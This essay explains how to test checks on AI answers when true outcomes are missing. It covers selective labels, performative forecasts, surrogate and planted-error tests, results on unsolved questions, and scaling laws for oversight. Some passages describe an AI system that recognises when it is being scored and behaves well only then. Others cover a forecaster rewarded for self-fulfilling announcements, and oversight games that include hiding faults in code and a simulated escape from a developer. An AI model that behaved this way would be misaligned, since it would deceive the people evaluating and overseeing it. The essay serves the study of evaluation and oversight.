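The answer to a conditional question is revealed only if the condition is met. If the Democrats lose, nobody finds out what would have happened if they had won. Bail decisions are the standard example, because courts never see what jailed suspects would have done if released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017, because the decision selects which cases get a label.

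The missing outcomes aren't a random sample. Judges jail the suspects who worry them most, sometimes for reasons that aren't in any file, such as how a suspect behaved in court. A system that would have released these people might look good only because nobody could observe what they would have done.

Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solved this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and out of every 100 suspects a lenient judge releases 90 and a strict judge releases 80. The tester has the system pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 that it would have jailed, then compares the recorded behaviour of the remaining 80 with that of the strict judge's 80. If 14 of the system's group offended again and 17 of the strict judge's did, the system chose better. This method can test which additional suspects the system would jail, but not which jailed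 suspects it would release.

Where mistakes do little harm, randomly approving some cases can supply the rest of the missing outcomes. A bank can lend small sums to a few randomly chosen applicants whom its system would reject, and see who repays. Courts can hardly do the same, because they would have to release dangerous suspects to collect the data.

If users act only on the AI system's answers that pass a check, they can use later outcomes to measure the check's precision but not its recall, because nobody follows up the right answers that it rejected. They can't calculate its likelihood ratio either. Where it is safe, users can follow up a small random sample of the rejected answers.

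### Predictions that change what they predict

A widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making depositors withdraw their money. A flood warning can prevent the flooding it predicts by prompting people to raise barriers. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative. Outcomes are a poor test of them, since the bank's failure seems to confirm a forecast that may have caused it.

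Even a proper scoring rule can go wrong. Suppose, for example, that when a trusted system announces a probability p that a bank will fail, the bank's actual chance of failing becomes 0.1 + 0.8p.

| Announced chance | Actual chance of failure | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only calibrated announcement is 50%, and it has the worst Brier score. The two extreme announcements tie for the best score, because both make the outcome easier to predict. Training a system to minimise its Brier score would therefore not favour the announcement that probably saves the bank over the one that probably ruins it.

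A tester can keep a forecast from affecting the outcome by sealing it until the question resolves. Honest forecasting then gives the best expected score again. But sealed forecasts only test how well the system predicts what happens when nobody hears the forecast. A user who intends to publish a forecast needs to know what would happen after each possible announcement, and only one of those predictions can ever be checked, because only one announcement will be made.

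### Systems that behave well only while someone is scoring

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests, reduced pollution during them, and let it rise again on the road. The cars' excellent laboratory results were therefore almost useless as evidence of how much they polluted in normal driving. An AI system could learn to behave the same way if training rewarded it only when somebody was scoring its work.

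More trials of the same kind don't help. A thousand scored questions without a failure would put the failure rate below about 0.3%, but only for questions that the system takes to be scored. The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the system's real use, and a system that can recognise a trial breaks this assumption.

Researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Testers of AI systems can similarly let a system do its normal work, then choose some of its answers at random and score only those. If nothing distinguishes these answers in advance, the system can't limit its good behaviour to the answers that will be scored.

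This reply is strong when any answer might be scored later. It doesn't cover questions that will never resolve, because a capable system can identify those from the question itself, without detecting a hidden test. For example, nobody will learn what would have happened if the city had bought buses instead of trams.

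## Testing the checks on questions with known answers

Before relying on a check for a question that will never be resolved, a tester can try it on questions people have already answered. The tester hides the answers, has the check judge a set of right and wrong responses, and counts how many of each it passes. The two pass rates give a likelihood ratio, which the tester applies to the questions nobody can answer.

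The strategy assumes that pass rates are about the same on questions with and without known answers. Even if this is true, precision may differ between the two, because it also depends on how often the system is right.

### Three ways to run the test

The simplest design uses surrogate questions, such as hard exam questions. Models get some of them right and some wrong, so the tester can measure how often the check passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones.

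Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests checks that include human judgement. It uses models that know more than most people but less than experts. Non-experts try to get correct answers out of the model using the method under test, and experts who took no part mark the results. The non-experts know less than the model, as everyone would with a superhuman system. When Bowman and colleagues tried this in 2022, people who could chat with an unreliable model answered more accurately than the model alone or people alone. Sandwiching can measure both pass rates for a check, but it needs experts who know more than the model, and they are harder to find now than in 2022.

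A tester can also insert a known mistake and see whether the check finds it. *BrokenMath* (2025) contains 504 false but plausible theorems adapted from competition problems. An expert refined the wording and discarded candidates that were too easy to spot as false. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar test, BrokenArXiv, in which each false statement contradicts a main result of a recent research paper. Any proof of such a statement is wrong, so the tester knows, without having to find the flaw, that a check should reject it.

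Planting errors shows only how often a check accepts wrong answers, and only for the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. A check that rejected everything would catch every planted error, so the tester also has to include correct answers and measure how often the check rejects them.

A check can agree with human judges on most items and still miss most of the faulty ones. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models could replace human judges in finding faulty items in BLiMP, a grammar benchmark made of sentence pairs. The models agreed with the majority of human judges about 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But only 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, and the models found only 9% to 20% of the faulty ones, while a single person found 47%.

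### From exam questions to unsolved ones

Nie and colleagues tested their checks on surrogate questions, then used one on unsolved questions. They collected the unsolved questions from about 3 million unanswered posts on 80 Stack Exchange sites. They filtered these by age, views and votes to 33,916, used language models to judge clarity and difficulty, which left 7,685, and had people choose the final 500. More than 300 came from two mathematics sites. Others include requests to identify the first overland road from Sweden to Finland and a half-remembered story about an assassin on a space station.

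The surrogates came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts in many fields. Nie and colleagues tried more than 40 versions of their checks on 500 answers. The check that required approval from two models had the best precision, 40% at 25% recall. This figure probably overstates the check's precision, since the highest of so many noisy scores is likely to be partly due to luck.

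For the unsolved questions, they used a cheaper check with only one model, OpenAI's o3. It has three stages:

1. The model guesses which question the answer was meant for, and compares its guess with the real question.
2. It looks for factual and logical errors.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct.

The check runs each stage three times, and an answer passes only if every run approves it. On the exam, it had a precision of 31.0% and a recall of 34.4%. The published percentages imply that it passed 22 of 64 right answers (34%) and 49 of 432 wrong ones (11%), so a right answer was about three times as likely to pass as a wrong one. Running each stage five times instead of three lowered both precision and recall.

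The exam also exposed weaknesses in the checks that nobody could have measured on unsolved questions. The simple checks favoured models from their own developer, and the o3 check removed most of this bias. When six checks of varying strength ranked five models by the quality of their answers, four of the five models came first under at least one check. Only the strongest check gave the correct ranking, so Nie and colleagues advise against building leaderboards from checks alone.

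They also tested the premise directly on 30 more Stack Exchange questions with known answers, and the checks were about as accurate as on the exam. This is mildly reassuring, but 30 questions is a small sample, and similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar pass rates. Because these questions had accepted answers, the test also couldn't show whether the rates carry over to questions without them.

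Eight models then answered the 500 unsolved questions. For 144 questions, at least one answer passed. People were able to examine the answers to 91 of these, and found a correct answer to 10 of the 91, or 11%.

### Why precision fell from 31% to 11%

Some of the fall may come from which answers were examined. Nie and colleagues warn that these were probably worse than the rest, because proving an answer wrong is easier than proving it right. The overall figure could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the other 53 questions had a correct answer, to 44%, if all of them did.

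Right answers were probably also rarer. On the exam, 13% of the answers were right before the check. If that share were only about 4%, precision would fall to 11% with a likelihood ratio of 3. The fall in precision is therefore compatible with the premise.

Anyone can count a check's overall pass rate without labels. If a check passes 34% of right answers and 11% of wrong ones, it should pass at least 11% of any mixture of the two. Four of the five models that took the exam also answered the unsolved questions, and only 100 of their 2,000 answers (5%) passed, so at least one of the two pass rates almost certainly changed from its value on the exam. Any tester can repeat this comparison, but an overall pass rate between the two measured rates wouldn't prove that they had carried over to the new questions.

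A small human review suggests that the check's precision was poor on the unsolved questions because right answers were so rare. Reviewers marked 100 answers to 25 of these questions, including answers that the check had rejected, and found only one that was right. The check passed that answer and two wrong ones, so it passed about 2% of the wrong answers, compared with 11% on the exam. It agreed with the reviewers on 98 of the 100 answers, but it would have agreed on 99 if it had rejected everything.

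One right answer is too few to estimate how often right answers pass, so the check's likelihood ratio on the unsolved questions is unknown. The check was more informative than on the exam if right answers still passed 34% of the time, but it gave no information if they passed only as often as wrong ones.

The exam also did little to reveal a common kind of false pass, in which the wrong answer cites references that don't exist. The o3 check relied on reasoning and wasn't built to search the web, so it could easily miss an invented paper. Missing one matters less on an exam with short answers than on a question about history or a proof that relies on a published theorem. A surrogate test can't measure how often a check misses a mistake that hardly ever occurs in the surrogates.

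### Harder questions and stronger systems

How often a check passes wrong answers also depends on which model wrote them. The o3 check passed 15% of the answers from o3-pro, the strongest of the eight models, but about 1% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Better answers can't explain much of this gap, because people examined 46 of the o3-pro answers that passed and found 42 of them wrong.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) found the same pattern on questions with known answers. Stronger models' mistakes were harder for other models to detect. Checks also passed fewer right answers as problems got harder, while the share of wrong answers they passed did not vary predictably with difficulty. Testing a check on moderately hard questions and weaker systems can therefore overstate how well it will work on harder questions and stronger systems. Suppose a check passes 90% of right answers and 30%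 of wrong ones in testing. If harder questions lower the first figure to 70% and a stronger system raises the second to 40%, the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 3 to 1.75.

Difficulty can even reverse which of two checks is better. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, compared an ordinary model judge with a method that tests whether a proposed solution is useful. The method works as follows:

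1. Someone finds questions closely related to the unsolved one, whose answers are known.
2. A model tries to answer them with the proposed solution in front of it as an example.
3. The solution's score is the share of these attempts that succeed.

The idea is that a sound solution contains a method that works on similar problems, while a wrong one misleads or adds nothing. The related questions can't be so easy that the model solves them anyway, or so hard that it always fails. The table shows how often each check, using the model GPT-OSS-20B, scored a right solution above a wrong one (guessing would give 50%).

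| Questions | Ordinary judge | Related questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contest maths | 69% | 64% |
| Graduate maths, first set | 51% | 62% |
| Graduate maths, second set | 49% | 70% |

A tester who compared the two on contest problems would have chosen the ordinary judge, which was no better than a coin toss on graduate maths. The solution it ranked highest was right 93.5% of the time on the contest problems and 43% to 45% of the time on the graduate ones. The graduate-level labels came from agreement among models, so the exact figures are doubtful. But on a separate set of research-level questions, where experts had checked every solution, the judge also became much worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as the questions got harder.

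Testers can unknowingly invalidate a test by letting a judge see reference answers that it won't have in later use. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) measured the effect on 4,530 answers about solar cells, with correct values calculated from 45,441 experimental records. Without the reference answers, agreement for the leading judges fell to 0.557, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Supplying relevant passages raised it only to 0.576. Smaller judges ranked models that had answered from memory and made things up above the others.

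### Tests on unsolved problems in 2026

Progress on the Stack Exchange questions has stalled for lack of people to check the answers. A June 2026 copy of the project's website, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, lists 10 questions as solved by models, the same number as in September 2025. GPT-5's answers to 88 questions had passed the check, more than any other model's, but people had confirmed none of them. Some of those answers may be correct but not yet reviewed. UQ's *DeepSeek R1*, which lists that model's answers, still marked some from August 2025 as needing human verification.

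*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with a check for mathematical proofs. The researchers collected 18 research problems with no known solution from seven experts. In one set of runs, their system wrote 214 proofs and its check accepted 17. The experts agreed that all 17 were right. If most of the 197 rejected proofs were wrong, the check accepted almost none of the wrong proofs.

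An and colleagues designed the check around mistakes they had seen models make. It compares the problem statement word by word with the original, because models sometimes prove an easier theorem than the one they were given. It also compares each cited theorem with its source, which should catch the kind of invented references that got past the o3 check. But the two projects used different models and questions, so comparing their results can't show how much the citation check helped. All 17 accepted proofs were correct, but that is compatible with a true error rate of up to 16% among accepted proofs, perhaps higher, since the 17 proofs covered at most five problems.

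Other tests avoid the need for such checks by accepting only formal proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave AI systems 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 for each attempt. Only the newest model solved any, with a success rate of 3%. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses nearly 500 conjectures about integer sequences, partly because simple statements about integers are less likely to be mistranslated into Lean. These tests measure problem-solving, but they could also supply labels for testing other checks. A tester could run a check on the ordinary written proofs and compare its results with Lean's. The comparison would be more reliable for correct proofs than for incorrect ones, because a written proof may be correct even if its translation into Lean fails.

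Even the claim that a problem is unsolved needs checking. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a study in which an AI system searched for solutions to 700 problems listed as open on a site of Paul Erdős's problems. The system and the experts who reviewed its work settled 13, but eight already had solutions in the literature.

The number of unverified answers is growing quickly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from about 4,000 attempted problems, and that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. The unverified manuscripts would make a good test set if someone recorded a check's results on them now and compared those results with what mathematicians later conclude.

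### Mistakes that people can't recognise

A more basic objection to all tests of this kind is that they use questions people can answer, and people can also recognize most of the mistakes a system makes on those questions. A superhuman system may make other mistakes on questions that only it can answer, and a check most needs to catch those. An answer key can also contain errors that all the experts share. A system that repeats such an error is marked correct, and so is a check that accepts it. A model that reports what well-informed people would believe, like ARC's human simulator, would do very well on these tests.

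One reply is to use problems that people or machines solved only after a model's training ended, so that its mistakes are on questions that were unsolved when it was trained. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, collected 110 mathematical problems whose solutions appeared in 2026 and 90 that were still open. They gave seven AI agents 40 of the solved problems and 10 of the open ones. Without access to outside material, the agents each solved between zero and seven of the 40. With the live web, they solved up to 27, nearly always by finding the published solution. They solved none of the open problems without finding a published solution.

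A solution's date doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't seen it. For 55 of the 110 problems, an AI system had supplied the key mathematics, and a later model from the same developer may have learned from that work. Yao and colleagues exclude such problems for the models concerned.

Recently solved problems also give a tester few right answers to work with. If a check passed five of seven right answers, its true pass rate for right answers could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. The problems solved this year were also presumably easier than those still open, so pass rates may change again on the open ones. Recently solved problems are therefore closer to the questions that matter, but testing on them still doesn't show how a check performs on those questions.

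A second reply is to reproduce the gap in ability at a lower level. A weak model, standing in for people judging a superhuman system, judges a strong model on questions whose answers people know. Such experiments cost little to run and can cover many pairs of models. But weak models and people don't fail in the same way. In the debate experiments of Carro and colleagues, people's judgements improved while most of the weaker models' did not. Models also have many errors in common that people may not make. And because people can mark the strong model's answers, the experiment still includes only mistakes that people can recognise.

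Testers can instead measure how a check changes as the gap widens, and extend the trend. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with games between an overseer, called the Guard, and a player trying to defeat it, called Houdini. They gave each model a rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) ÷ 400))

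A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent should win about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play, then rise linearly with general ability, then level off once the model plays perfectly.

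In one game, Houdini hid a fault in a program that still passed its ordinary tests, and the Guard had to spot it. More capable models were better at producing faults that worked, but those faults were no more likely to fool the Guard. This is encouraging, although the faults were simple and often obvious to people. The other games were a debate, the party game Mafia, and a simulated attempt by an AI system to escape from its developer.

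Engels and colleagues also used the ratings to study oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages with an 80% chance each succeed together only 51% of the time. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they calculated the chance of success with the best number of stages:

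| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden faults in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

These percentages are extrapolations under strong assumptions. Engels and colleagues told the models to misbehave instead of studying models that did so on their own, treated the stages as independent, and assumed that the lines stay straight. The last assumption matters most for superhuman systems, because every point on the lines came from models whose success people could judge. If a check starts to fail only when the system's mistakes become too subtle for people to recognise, the measured trend could look steady until then.

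Testers can also make surrogates more realistic by adding difficulties such as misleading cues, as Canavan and colleagues did, but they can add only those that somebody has thought of.

Planted errors can also test a check on some questions whose answers nobody knows, because two contradictory answers can't both be right. Suppose a system writes a proof of a conjecture that nobody can settle and then, when asked, a proof of its negation. If a check passes both, at least one of those passes is false. Repeating this on many conjectures gives a minimum number of false passes on questions humans can't answer. It doesn't measure how often the check passes right answers, and it can't catch a check that passes only the wrong proof in each pair.
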